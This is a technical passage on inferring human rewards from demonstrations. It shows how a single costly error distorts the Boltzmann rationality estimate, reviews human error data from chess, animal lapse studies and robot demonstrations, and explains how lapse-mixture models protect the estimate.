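Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found a similar effect with real people in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They collected trajectories from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumes near-optimal piloting can account for such crashes only by changing its estimate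 of the pad's position. The error in the inferred position fell as the researchers gradually replaced this assumption with a model of how the players actually behaved.

### If the cost is free, β hardly moves

If a learner estimates both β and how much the demonstrator minds danger, it can explain her choice of the icy road by a lower β or by less concern about danger. Maximum likelihood favors whichever explanation does less harm to the fit on her other choices.

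Suppose her 100 routine choices each involve one minute of delay and no danger. If the learner knows that the danger is as bad as a 30-minute delay, its best fit is β = 1.27, with a log-likelihood of −52.7. If it can adjust the penalty for danger, it can set that penalty below 10 minutes, which makes the icy road a sensible choice. It can then keep β at 3.89 and reach a log-likelihood of about −9.8. The second fit is better by 43 nats because the routine choices involve no danger, so lowering the penalty doesn't make them any less likely.

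Most learners know something about the cost, but not its exact value. Suppose the learner has a normal prior for the cost, centred on 30 minutes, and looks for the most probable combination of cost and β. The result depends on the prior's standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Inferred cost of the danger | Estimated β | Predicted routine error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cost known) | 30 minutes | 1.27 | 22% |
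| 1 minute | 28.7 minutes | 1.35 | 21% |
| 2 minutes | 23.1 minutes | 1.73 | 15% |
| 3 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 3.87 | 2% |
| 10 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 3.91 | 2% |

The switch between the two explanations is fairly abrupt. Moving the cost from 30 minutes to 10 loses 50 nats under a prior with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, but only 22 under one with a standard deviation of 3. Lowering β alone loses 43. Narrowing the prior from 3 minutes to 2 can therefore change the learner's inference from "she is careful and doesn't mind danger" to "she minds danger and is careless". She is in fact careful and minds danger, but the learner can't infer this under either prior because the model doesn't allow for a slip unrelated to her values.

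β collapses only when something prevents the learner from changing the penalty it infers for the bad outcome. A firm prior does this, and so does a known reward, as in the calibration by Ghosal and colleagues, where any error can only lower the estimate of the person's rationality. The remaining possibility is that the bad outcome shares features with routine choices, so reducing its penalty would make many good routine choices look like mistakes.

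### Feature matching with delay and crashes

The role of shared features is clearest in maximum entropy IRL, where the reward is usually a weighted sum of *features*, measurable properties such as minutes of delay. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns from an expert's routes to prefer roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, whereas a robot that only copied the expert's turns would fail at a junction the expert never visited.

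The learner adds up each feature along a trajectory to get its *feature count*. If a feature is either 0 or 1 in each state, then, as *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this is just the number of times the trajectory visits a state that has the feature. The learner then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the slope of the log-likelihood:

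slope for each weight = demonstrated feature count − expected feature count

At the best fit, every slope is zero, so the model's expected amount of each feature equals the amount the person produced. This gives one equation for each weight. The rule from the running example, that expected regret equals observed regret, is the special case with a single feature.

This method usually fixes β at 1, as *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) does with the equivalent parameter, so the overall size of the weights determines how reliable the driver's predicted choices are, as β otherwise would. If her weight on a minute of delay falls from 3.89 to 1.27, the model predicts less reliable choices about delay, just as it would if β had fallen.

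The features are now minutes of delay and expected crashes. As before, the icy road carries a 1 percent chance of a crash as bad as losing 3,000 minutes, so the risk is equivalent to an expected loss of 30 minutes. She makes the 100 routine choices, each involving one minute of delay. She also has 20 opportunities to save 10 minutes by taking the icy road, and she takes it once.

There are two equations and two weights, so the learner can match both features exactly:

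- The routine error rate must be 2 percent, which gives a weight of ln 49, or 3.89, per minute of delay.
- The model must expect her to take the icy road once in 20 opportunities, which puts the danger at 10 + ln(19)/3.89, or 10.8 minutes.

The weight on delay is the same as before the error, but the inferred penalty for a crash is 1,080 minutes, about a third of the true figure. She declined the road 19 times out of 20, yet the learner still infers that it was nearly worth taking. If she had declined it 999 times out of 1,000, the inferred danger would be 11.8 minutes. In the Boltzmann model, someone with β = 3.89 who takes a road even once in a thousand opportunities must be close to indifferent about it.

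The result is very different when some of her routine choices also involve the risk of a crash. Suppose 50 of the 100 choices involve one minute of delay, as before. In the other 50, she can avoid the icy road by taking a 29-minute detour, which leaves a cost gap of 1 in favour of the detour. She gets one choice of each kind wrong. She then makes the error of taking the icy road to save 10 minutes, where the cost gap is 20.

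The learner shrinks both weights rather than lowering the penalty for the danger to about 10 minutes, which would now make each of the 49 long detours a mistake of about 19 minutes. The weight on a minute of delay falls from 3.89 to 0.41, and the weight on a crash falls by almost as large a factor. The inferred penalty for a crash rises to about 3,700 minutes. This is much closer to the truth than 1,080, but the model now predicts that she gets 40 percent of the one-minute choices wrong, when she got 2 percent wrong.

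In this example the learner roughly recovers her priorities, but not how consistently she follows them. If all the weights kept shrinking to zero, the reward would be zero everywhere. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a zero reward is consistent with any expert because it makes every policy optimal, but it conveys no preference.

A designer can therefore influence which estimates an accident distorts by choosing the features. If every kind of accident has its own feature, one accident mostly distorts the inferred penalty for that kind of accident. If a few features describe everything, it affects the learner's confidence in every choice. Separate features do not solve the problem, however, because they protect β by leading the learner to infer that the driver does not much mind a crash.

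### Evidence that a low β does less harm than a high one

A flattened reward may not matter much if it makes the learner cautious and still ranks the options correctly. Ghosal and colleagues use three propositions and a set of experiments to argue for erring toward a low β.

One of the propositions is that, if a person always chooses optimally, her true reward is a maximum likelihood estimate at any β. This is not true in general, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also depends on the reward. If the quiet road is better by 1 unit and she always takes it, the hypothesis that it is better by 2 units fits her choices more closely at every β above zero. The argument here needs only a narrower claim, which is true. When two hypotheses have equal gaps in opposite directions, a correct choice is never evidence against the true one at any positive β.

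Another proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. The remaining one is that a high β penalizes the true reward exponentially after a mistake. Together they suggest that too low a β leaves the learner uncertain, while too high a β can make it confident in the wrong reward.

In the running example, suppose the person is careless and gets 22 percent of routine choices wrong, but the learner assumes β = 3.89. Two consistent choices are then enough for the learner to reach odds of 2,401 to 1. When her first two choices agree, both are wrong about 7 percent of the time, but the learner assigns this a probability of 0.04 percent. In the reverse case, where the learner assumes β = 1.27 for a careful person, it only has to watch four more choices to reach 1,000 to 1 than it would with the correct β.

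Ghosal and colleagues tested this in simulation, using a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours. The learner had to infer the reward for each colour from 5 pieces of feedback. They compared a learner that assumed β = 1 with one that fitted β on known rewards and one that was given the true value. They mainly measured how much reward a robot would lose by following the inferred reward, on a scale where 0 is optimal behaviour and 1 is random behaviour.

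When the simulated person was much noisier than β = 1, the default learner did much worse than the other two. When she was more reliable than β = 1, the default learner's robot behaved about as well as the others, but its inferred reward was less accurate. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to rewards that differ by a constant and so lead to the same behaviour. Flattening would also produce this pattern. In the quiet-road example, an average of 0.56 is much further from the true value of 1 than an average of 0.96, but the robot takes the same road in both cases.

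Fitting β also helped with some people who did not follow the Boltzmann model. For a simulated person who both undervalued the future and paid too much attention to extreme rewards, the loss was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the person. For people who were only shortsighted, lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought the default learner closer to the learners with a fitted β and a perfect model, and raising it to 5 made it worse. Fitting β did not help with people who were too optimistic about their luck.

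They also ran a study with 7 people, who each gave 5 demonstrations and 5 comparisons for each of 5 rewards. The demonstrations were hard to give because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person did not press a key. A fitted β gave better results than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the learner chose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). With so few people, the study is better evidence that β matters than of the size of its effect.

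This task allowed one kind of costly error, failing to reach the goal within 25 steps, which lost the person a 250-point bonus. The researchers fitted β to a person's feedback on the other four rewards, so a single failure there could have lowered the estimate used for the fifth. They did not separate such failures from ordinary noise.

A sensitivity test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* supports this. It tried every pairing of true and assumed β from four values, which ranged from an expert who acts at random to one who acts optimally. The learner saw 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, with 30 random seeds, and was scored on how closely its probability for the best action matched the expert's. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed the expert was less rational than it really was. Overall, slightly underestimating the expert's rationality was better than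 overestimating it.

### Where the case for a low β runs out

Neither set of experiments isolates the effect of one extreme mistake, which limits how widely the advice applies. The second test supports a slight underestimate of β, but the costly error in the running example divides the estimate by three.

A low β also distorts the inferred reward in a way that more data cannot correct. Suppose that over 100 drives home she takes the quiet road 98 times, because noise is as bad for her as one extra minute. The learner is given the value she places on a minute and has to estimate how bad the noise is for her. With β = 3.89, it infers one minute. With β fixed at 1.27, the same choices imply a larger difference between the roads, so it infers 3.1 minutes, and further drives would only reduce its uncertainty around that wrong figure. An assistant using this estimate would take a three-minute detour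 to spare her noise that is only as bad for her as one extra minute.

This looks like the opposite of flattening, but it has the same cause. Her choices determine the product of β and the cost gap, so with enough data, a β that is too low makes the inferred gap too large. With little data, or with hypotheses that limit the size of the reward, the learner stays uncertain. Ghosal and colleagues' simulations could show only the milder effect, because they gave every candidate reward the same overall size.

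Their own results also show that underestimating β can lead to large losses when the learner chooses which feedback to request. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping the robot and 10 for comparisons. The default learner assumed 1 for all three, so it underestimated how reliable comparisons were. Much of its loss came from requesting the wrong kind of feedback, and using the correct β to choose the feedback greatly reduced that loss.

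Hong and colleagues offer a way to judge which β describes the person better overall. They prove that, under a smoothness condition on how choice probabilities respond to the reward, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the *KL divergence* between the person's behaviour and the learner's model. The KL divergence is the average number of nats by which the log-probability of the person's choices under the model falls below their true log-probability.

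Suppose her true error rate is 2 percent on routine choices and 1 percent on choices with a gap of 20, and that one choice in 101 has the large gap. With β = 3.89, the model fits the routine choices well and the rare costly ones badly, and the average divergence is 0.007 nats per choice. With β = 1.27, the average is 0.18 nats, about 25 times as much, because the model fits every routine choice poorly. By this measure the higher estimate describes her much better, although the learner abandoned it after a single error.

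Returning β to 3.89 and changing nothing else is still unsafe. The guarantee from Hong and colleagues holds on average over all the data sets she might produce, and a data set containing a one-in-a-hundred error at gap 20 is unlucky. On that data set, a learner with β fixed at 3.89 still receives 77 nats of evidence that she does not mind the icy road.

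## What human data show about costly errors

Researchers can test the Boltzmann model on choices whose costs are already known. Someone who gets 2 percent of choices wrong at a cost gap of 1 has odds of 49 to 1 of choosing correctly. Under the model, doubling the gap should square those odds, to 2,401 to 1, and cut the error rate to 0.04 percent. If people also make some errors regardless of cost, the error rate will instead level off at a floor as the gap grows. With a floor of 1 percent, the costly error in the running example would be fairly ordinary instead of practically impossible.

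The test requires errors whose severity is known and enough choices to include the rare errors. Chess endgames meet both conditions better than most human activities.

### Chess endgames

Computers have solved almost every chess position with six or fewer pieces and stored the results in *tablebases*, which show whether each legal move wins, draws or loses if both sides play perfectly from then on. Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, used tablebases to grade about 227 million moves by 237,000 experienced players on the website Lichess. In every position, the player had at least one winning move and at least one that turned the win into a draw or a loss.

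Players gave up a win on about 6 percent of moves. They usually did so by choosing a drawing move, which in theory loses half a point, and occasionally by choosing a losing move, which loses a full point. Drawing moves were also more often available, so it is fairer to compare how often players chose each individual drawing move with how often they chose each individual losing move.

| Type of move | Cost in points | Average number available | Share of choices | Share per available move |
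|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 0 | 15.5 | 94% | 6.1% |
| Drawing | ½ | 3.8 | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Losing | 1 | 1.3 | 0.6% | 0.5% |

(Salant and Spenkuch round the error shares to 5 and 1 percent. The more exact figures here follow from their standard deviations.)

People make larger errors less often, but the frequency falls more slowly as errors grow. A move that loses half a point is 4.3 times less likely than one that loses nothing, and a move that loses a full point is 2.9 times less likely than one that loses half a point. Under the Boltzmann model, the two factors would be equal.

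Either a floor or differences between players would produce this pattern. Averaging over people with different values of β always flattens the curve, because the least reliable people make most of the worst errors. The averages also mix different positions, and positions with many losing moves may be unusual in other ways.

*Complexity and Choice* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives a cleaner comparison. Replacing one losing move with a drawing move, in otherwise similar positions, raised the rate of mistakes by 0.84 percentage points. The table implies nearly the same figure, 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. If errors did not depend on their cost, the replacement would not have changed the rate.

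So cost matters in chess, but these data can't show what happens at extreme costs because the larger gap is only twice the smaller one. In the running example, it is 20 times as large.

How many points an error loses is also debatable, because human opponents make mistakes too. Players who had just given away a win still won 31 percent of those games and drew 49 percent, averaging about 0.56 points. Players who made a winning move averaged 0.84. The difference of 0.28 is well below the half point that even the smaller error loses in theory.

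### The same cost, different error rates

Players err much more often in harder positions, even when the same points are at stake. When they could force checkmate within 15 moves, they gave the win away about 3 percent of the time. When the quickest forced checkmate was more than 60 moves away, they did so over 20 percent of the time. For a choice between two options, β would have to fall by a factor of 2.5 to match that increase, even though the players are the same.

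Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, found a similar pattern in 24.6 million amateur moves and 880,000 moves from international tournaments. They measured how dangerous a position was by the fraction of its legal moves that were blunders, meaning moves that turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A simple rule fitted the results well, in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder:

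P(blunder) = b / (c(n − b) + b)

Here n is the number of legal moves and b is the number of those moves that are blunders. The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. If 10 of 20 moves are blunders, the rule predicts that amateurs blunder 6 percent of the time and tournament players 1 percent. If 18 of 20 are blunders, the predicted rates rise to 38 percent for amateurs and 8 percent for tournament players.

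Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90 percent of the available moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did when 30 percent were. In a test where guessing would be right half the time, features of the position predicted blunders better than the players' ratings did, with 75 percent accuracy compared with 55 percent. Anderson and colleagues counted all blunders alike, whether they lost a half point or a full one, so their fit can't show how the error rate depends on the points at stake.

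A learner that uses only how much moves differ in value would attribute these differences to the player's rationality. If most of its data came from her hard endgames, it would estimate a low β and then predict careless play in easy ones.

Salant and Spenkuch also tested how players choose. In their satisficing model, a player considers moves one at a time and plays the first that seems good enough. If one winning move becomes harder to judge, she is more likely to pass over it and play a different winning move. If she instead compared her rough estimates of all the moves and took the highest, she would play the other winning moves less often, because the harder move's noisier estimate would more often be the highest by chance. The data fit the first pattern, and the test rejected the second pattern for more than 80 percent of players with at least 1,000 recorded choices.

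This matters for costly errors because the cost gap compares the chosen move with the best one, and a satisficing player may never look at the best one. If she considers a losing move first and misjudges it, she plays it, however good the alternatives were. (Jeon and colleagues' satisficing person is different, because she accepts a certain average loss.)

### Trembles and dominated lotteries

To allow for errors that don't depend on cost, economists add a *tremble*, a small constant probability that a person picks an option regardless of its value. Harless and Camerer (1994) gave every choice in a set of lottery experiments the same chance of error, and Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) added a tremble to models in which a person's attitude to risk varies from choice to choice.

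Dominated lotteries show why a tremble is useful. Suppose one lottery pays £20 on heads and another pays £18 on heads, and neither pays anything on tails. No attitude to risk makes the second one better. A model in which only the attitude to risk varies therefore gives the second lottery zero probability of being chosen, and one person choosing it would refute the model. Adding a tremble prevents this by giving every choice a probability above zero.

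Such choices are good for identifying errors, since the experimenter doesn't need to know how the person feels about risk, but they are less useful for studying costly errors. The £18 lottery is worse by only £1 on average, so choosing it is an obvious error but a small one, like the driver's choice of the side street. If people rarely choose it, that is evidence against the Boltzmann model at small gaps, where the model predicts many errors. It doesn't show whether the tremble rate stays the same when £1,000 is at stake.

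In the chess data, players made mistakes in 3 percent of easy positions, which came mostly from fast games with an average of 1.7 seconds spent on each move. A constant tremble would be equally likely in easy and hard positions, so it can't explain an error rate above 3 percent in either. The additional mistakes in hard positions must have some other cause.

### Lapses that turn out to depend on reward

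Experiments on perception seem to offer better evidence of a floor on error rates. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* (Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues, 2021), rats judged whether a series of clicks or flashes was faster or slower than 12.5 per second and received water for correct answers. They made fewer errors as the difference became clearer, but some errors remained even on the easiest trials. Psychologists call these lapses. The lapse rates for the fastest and slowest series added up to 21 percent for clicks, 17 percent for flashes and 6 percent when clicks and flashes were presented together.

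But an error on an easier trial doesn't necessarily lose the rat more water. A correct answer earned 24 microlitres, however easy the trial was. A rat that is certain of the answer gives up 24 microlitres by choosing the other side, and can never give up more. So a rat that followed the Boltzmann model exactly would still make errors on the easiest trials, at a rate of 1/(1 + exp(24β)).

Testing whether lapses depend on cost requires changing the reward. When Pisupati and colleagues raised the reward for one answer from 24 to 36 microlitres, rats lapsed less often on trials where that answer was correct. When they lowered it to 16 in another group, rats lapsed more often on those trials. Lapses did not change on trials where the other answer was correct. The Boltzmann model predicts changes in the same direction. Under the model, a 10 percent error rate at 24 microlitres would fall to 3.6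 percent at 36 and rise to 19 percent at 16. Each group had only three rats, but the result is hard to explain if lapses do not depend on reward value.

Pisupati and colleagues explain the lapses as exploration. A rat that isn't sure how much reward each answer brings will sometimes try the one that seems worse to find out. Their model is a Boltzmann rule in which β falls as the rat becomes less certain of the values. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* supports this with data from two monkeys, which tended to learn more from rewards in sessions where they lapsed more (a correlation of 0.49 over 89 sessions). If fatigue caused the lapses, we would expect the monkeys to learn less in those sessions.

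A driver might likewise try the mountain road once to see how long it takes. The trip gives the driver useful information, so its true regret is less than 20 and might be zero. An IRL method can allow for this by including curiosity in the reward. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow used a model in which a mouse's goals can change over time, and found that one of two groups of mice in a maze had a goal that amounted to exploring the maze.

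A small minimum error rate may remain even when exploration is ruled out. On the trials in the rat experiment where a light showed where the water was, rats went the wrong way 0.3 to 1.1 percent of the time, with no clear change when the rewards changed. These errors are the study's best candidates for lapses that don't depend on the reward at stake, although the rewards differed by little more than a factor of two.

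### Lapses that come in spells

Lapses may depend on each other even where they don't depend on cost. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) fitted a model to the choices of 37 mice that turned a wheel to show which side of a screen a pattern was on. In the model, each mouse switches between several hidden strategies, which differ in their bias and in how much they rely on the pattern.

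A model with three strategies predicted the choices of all 37 mice better than one with independent lapses. The mouse paid close attention to the pattern in one strategy and mostly favoured the left or the right in the other two. One mouse was correct 90 percent of the time when it paid close attention and about 60 percent of the time otherwise. Spells of favouring one side typically lasted 12 or 13 choices. Independent lapses that made up 20 percent of choices would come in runs of 1.25 choices on average. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* also found that mice switched between performance states in tasks using sounds and images.

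The evidence from people is weaker. Ashwood and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 27 people compared the motion of two clouds of dots. For 24 of them, a model with two or three strategies fitted better than one with independent lapses. In the two-strategy model, which fitted most of them best, people were fairly engaged under both strategies but leaned towards one answer under the first and the other answer under the second. Their errors were therefore related over time, but these results don't show that they had stopped paying attention.

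Neither the mouse task nor the dot task tests whether high stakes would end a spell of inattention. A driver daydreaming on a familiar road, for example, may well start paying attention when she sees ice.

### Causes of a costly error

A learner cannot infer why the driver turned onto the icy road from the turn alone, but the cause determines whether she will make the same choice again.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) separates mistakes in goals, plans and actions. A person may misremember her goal, for example by stacking lettered blocks to spell "cwoer" instead of "cower". She may plan only a few steps ahead, and so start something she can't finish. Or she may have a good plan and carry it out badly, for example by dropping a block.

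In one of their puzzles, a character in a maze wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It uses its key on the first door before collecting two others, so it gets stuck at the second. As soon as the character opened the first door, the 18 people whose answers the researchers analysed recognised that it wanted the red gem, even though the gem was now out of reach. An observer that used the Boltzmann model shifted its guess towards the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. Because it assumed that the character had planned perfectly, it inferred the wrong goal, much as the learner with a fixed β inferred that the driver didn't mind danger.

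The failure was less serious when mistakes were easy to undo. In the block-stacking task, where the planning mistakes took only one or two actions to reverse, the Boltzmann observer matched people's judgements well. The researchers designed all of these mistakes themselves, so the experiments show how people interpret errors but not how often people make them.

The table applies these distinctions to the driver and includes one example from chess. Its last two columns are partly inferences from the experiments above, because no single study compared all five causes.

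| Cause | Example | Rarer when the cost is higher? | Recurs in the same situation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip of execution | She means to go straight on but turns one junction early | Probably little | Rarely |
| Inattention over several choices | She is upset by a phone call and misses three turns | Unclear | No, but errors come close together |
| False belief | She thinks the council has gritted the road | Only if she knows the cost | Yes, until she learns otherwise |
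| Failure to plan far enough | She skips a petrol station and runs out of fuel in the mountains | Only if the cost appears early enough | Often |
| Hard position | A chess player can't find a win that takes 60 moves | Somewhat | Yes, and for other people too |

A lapse mixture adds to the Boltzmann rule the assumption that people sometimes choose at random, with a fixed probability that is independent for each choice. Only slips come close to fitting this model. Errors from inattention also have little connection to the values at stake, but they are not independent, because one error makes another more likely soon afterwards.

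False beliefs, short plans and hard positions violate the assumption in different ways. The driver will keep taking the road as long as she thinks it is gritted, whatever it really costs. Such errors may look unrelated to cost across many people and beliefs, but hers are entirely predictable. A lapse mixture with a 2 percent lapse rate assigns a probability of about 1 percent to each wrong turn at this junction. If she takes the road on ten icy mornings, the model assigns a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ to all ten errors.

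Sometimes whole groups of people share an error. Anderson and colleagues found common chess endgame positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples they show, the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so there was no long-term reason to give the win away. Perhaps stronger players had learned a rule of thumb that fails in these positions, since slips or inattention wouldn't explain why they blundered more often.

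The size of a loss is a poor guide to its cause. *A Chess Firewall at Zero* (2016) separates blunders by how far ahead a chess program must search to recognise them. A shallow search is enough to recognise that a player has left her queen where the opponent can take it, but a subtle mistake may require a much deeper one. She might never leave her queen there again, but she could easily repeat the subtle mistake.

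### Robot demonstrations and human ratings

There is much less evidence about the choices that robots and other AI systems usually learn from. Chess players make separate decisions under clear rules, while a person demonstrating a task to a robot may have to control several movements at once and react to delays.

The limited evidence suggests that people repeat their errors in such tasks. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* studied people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together. They tended to act the same way whenever they were in the same state, even when that was inefficient. A model that learned these habits within a game of under three minutes predicted their actions far better than the Boltzmann model, which in some environments did no better than a random baseline. The Lunar Lander players studied by Hong and colleagues similarly crashed because they kept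 misjudging gravity. Neither result shows how the error rate changes with the cost of an error.

The small study by Ghosal and colleagues collected 175 answers to comparison questions. A 1 percent error floor would produce about two errors in a sample that size, too few to show whether errors become rarer as the gap grows.

Raters also have less to lose than chess players. A chess player who blunders may lose the game and some rating points. Someone paid to choose the better of two answers loses nothing directly if she clicks on the wrong one, even if it is far worse. A large difference in quality is easier to notice, which should make errors of judgement rarer, but it gives her little reason to click more carefully. A floor on the error rate therefore seems at least as likely in ratings as in chess, though measuring it would require pairs whose difference in quality is already known.

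## Lapse mixtures: allowing a small chance of random choice

The human data leave room for a small error rate that persists however much is at stake. A lapse mixture adds such a floor to the Boltzmann model. With probability 1 − ε the person follows the Boltzmann rule, and with probability ε she picks at random:

P(a) = (1 − ε) × exp(βQ(a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(b)) + ε / n

Here ε is the lapse rate and n is the number of options. The second term doesn't depend on the values of the options, so every option has a probability of at least ε/n. With a lapse rate of 2 percent, this minimum is 1 percent for two roads and 0.5 percent for four.

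For two options with cost gap d, the probability of an error is

P(error) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(βd))

A random pick between two options is wrong half the time, so the probability of an error never falls below ε/2. At β = 3.89, allowing lapses with ε = 0.02 raises the probability of the error at gap 20 from 1.6 × 10⁻³⁴ to 0.01, and its log-probability from −77.8 to −4.6. The log-probability would still be −4.6 at a gap of 2,000. This floor limits how much any one choice can count against an otherwise good explanation of the person's behaviour.

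### The running example with a 2 percent lapse rate

Suppose the designer fixes ε at 0.02 and the learner estimates only β. For the 100 routine choices, the best fit still makes the predicted error rate equal the observed 2 percent. Lapses supply one percentage point of that, so the Boltzmann part has to supply the other:

0.98 / (1 + exp(β)) = 0.01, which gives β = ln 97 ≈ 4.57

This is a little higher than the 3.89 of the plain Boltzmann model, because some of her routine errors may now be slips.

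Then she makes the costly error. At β = 4.57, the Boltzmann part gives it a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ and the lapse part gives it 0.01. A small change in β affects only the Boltzmann part, which remains negligible, so the estimate stays at 4.57. The log-likelihood of all 101 choices is −14.4 under the mixture and −52.7 under the best-fitting Boltzmann model, so the mixture makes the data about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as probable.

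By Bayes' rule, the probability that a particular choice was a lapse is the lapse part of that choice's probability divided by its total probability.

| Choice | Probability from a lapse | Probability from the Boltzmann rule | Probability that it was a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly error | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | nearly 1 |
| Routine error | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Correct routine choice | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

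A routine error could be a lapse or a misjudgement of a small difference, so the learner assigns each explanation a probability of one half. At a lapse rate of 2 percent, the expected number of lapses across all 100 choices, two errors and 98 correct, is two.

These probabilities determine how much each choice affects the estimate of β. Each choice's contribution to the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to β is its contribution under the Boltzmann model multiplied by the probability that it was not a lapse. For the costly error, this reduces the magnitude of the contribution from 20 to 4 × 10⁻³⁷ (20 × 2 × 10⁻³⁸).

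As a result, the largest errors are no longer the most influential. The next table shows the results of repeating the earlier experiment, which added one error of varying size to the 100 routine choices.

| Gap of the additional error | β, Boltzmann model | β, lapse mixture with ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| no such error | 3.89 | 4.57 |
| 1 | 3.49 | 3.89 |
| 2 | 3.18 | 4.53 |
| 5 | 2.59 | 4.57 |
| 20 | 1.27 | 4.57 |
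| 96 | 0 | 4.57 |

An additional error at gap 1 noticeably lowers the mixture's estimate, as it should, because it is evidence that she misjudges small differences. But an error at gap 5 is already so improbable under the Boltzmann rule that it must be a slip.

Repairing the estimate also corrects other inferences that use it. One choice of the quiet road gives odds of 49 to 1 that she prefers quiet, as it did before the costly error. But no matter how much is at stake, a single choice between two options can no longer give odds above 99 to 1, because she might have chosen at random.

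### How large the lapse rate needs to be

Even a tiny ε protects β from the costly error. The plain Boltzmann fit accommodates the error by lowering β, which reduces the log-likelihood by 43 nats. Treating the error as a lapse gives a better fit whenever it reduces the log-likelihood by less than that, which is true for any lapse rate above about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. A designer who doubts that people lapse once in fifty choices can assume once in a million and still get β = 3.89.

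Too large an ε causes a different problem.

| Fixed ε | Estimated β | Predicted routine error rate | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 22% | −52.7 |
| 0.000001 | 3.89 | 2% | −24.3 |
| 0.001 | 3.92 | 2% | −17.4 |
| 0.01 | 4.17 | 2% | −15.1 |
| 0.02 | 4.57 | 2% | −14.4 |
| 0.03 | 5.26 | 2% | −14.0 |
| 0.06 | infinite | 3% | −13.5 |
| 0.10 | infinite | 5% | −14.0 |

At ε = 0.04, random slips alone produce the observed 2 percent error rate on routine choices, so the model fits best when its Boltzmann part makes no errors. Above 0.04, the model predicts more routine errors than she made, even if the Boltzmann part makes none.

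These data also provide little information about the lapse rate. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.10 changes the log-likelihood by less than 2 nats, although the corresponding β goes from 4.17 to infinity.

### Estimating β and the lapse rate together

If the learner also has to estimate ε, the likelihood is highest when the rationality parameter is infinite, the extreme case in the table, and all three errors are attributed to lapses. With 3 errors in 101 choices, ε/2 = 3/101, so ε is about 0.06. The learner previously inferred that she was careless, but now infers that she never misjudges a value, however small the difference.

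The new mistake does the most harm when cost gaps are small. The dominated side street has a cost gap of 0.1. At β = 4.57 and ε = 0.02, she would choose it 39 percent of the time, so seeing her avoid it once is only 1.6-to-1 evidence that it is the worse route. At infinite β and ε = 0.06, she would choose it 3 percent of the time, so seeing her avoid it once is about 33-to-1 evidence. A learner with the second fit would draw firm conclusions from choices that are nearly random. If it had fixed β at 1 and fitted the size of the rewards, the rewards would have grown without limit.

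The joint fit errs in the opposite direction when she gets the costly choice right. Suppose her true values are β = 4.57 and ε = 0.02, and she again gets 2 of the 100 routine choices wrong. With probability 0.99, she gets the choice at gap 20 right. With no sign of a lapse in the data, the learner then sets ε to zero and returns β = 3.89, below the true value. With probability 0.01, she gets it wrong and the learner returns infinity.

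With more choices at large gaps, the two parameters can be estimated separately. At gap 20 the Boltzmann part predicts practically no errors, so the error rate there is ε/2. Once ε is known, the error rate at gap 1 determines β. Suppose she also makes the 99 further correct choices at gap 20 that left the Boltzmann estimate at 1.27. She has then made 1 error in 100 choices at the large gap and 2 in 100 at the small one. The joint fit gives ε = 0.02 and β = 4.57, which reproduces both rates exactly.

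A gap of 2, twice the usual stakes, would work nearly as well as a gap of 20, because at β = 4.57 misjudgements at that gap are already about a hundred times rarer than slips.

A hundred such choices are still rather few, and the fit at β = 4.57 is only 1.2 times as likely as the best fit with infinite β. Getting exactly 1 error in 100 was also a matter of luck. With a true error rate of 1 percent, she would make no errors at gap 20 with probability 0.37, exactly one with probability 0.37, and two or more with probability 0.26. If the routine choices again contain two errors, the learner would set ε to zero if she made no errors at gap 20, and β to infinity if she made two or more. With 1,000 choices at each gap and the same error rates, the correct fit is 5.6 times as likely as infinite β, and with 10,000 it is about 30 million times as likely.

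A prior can partly replace those additional choices. If the learner has only the original 101 choices and starts with a Beta(2, 98) prior for ε, a distribution between 0 and 1 with mean 0.02, the most probable combination is ε = 0.02 and β = 4.58. The prior supplies almost all the information about ε, so it should come from data on similar people and tasks.

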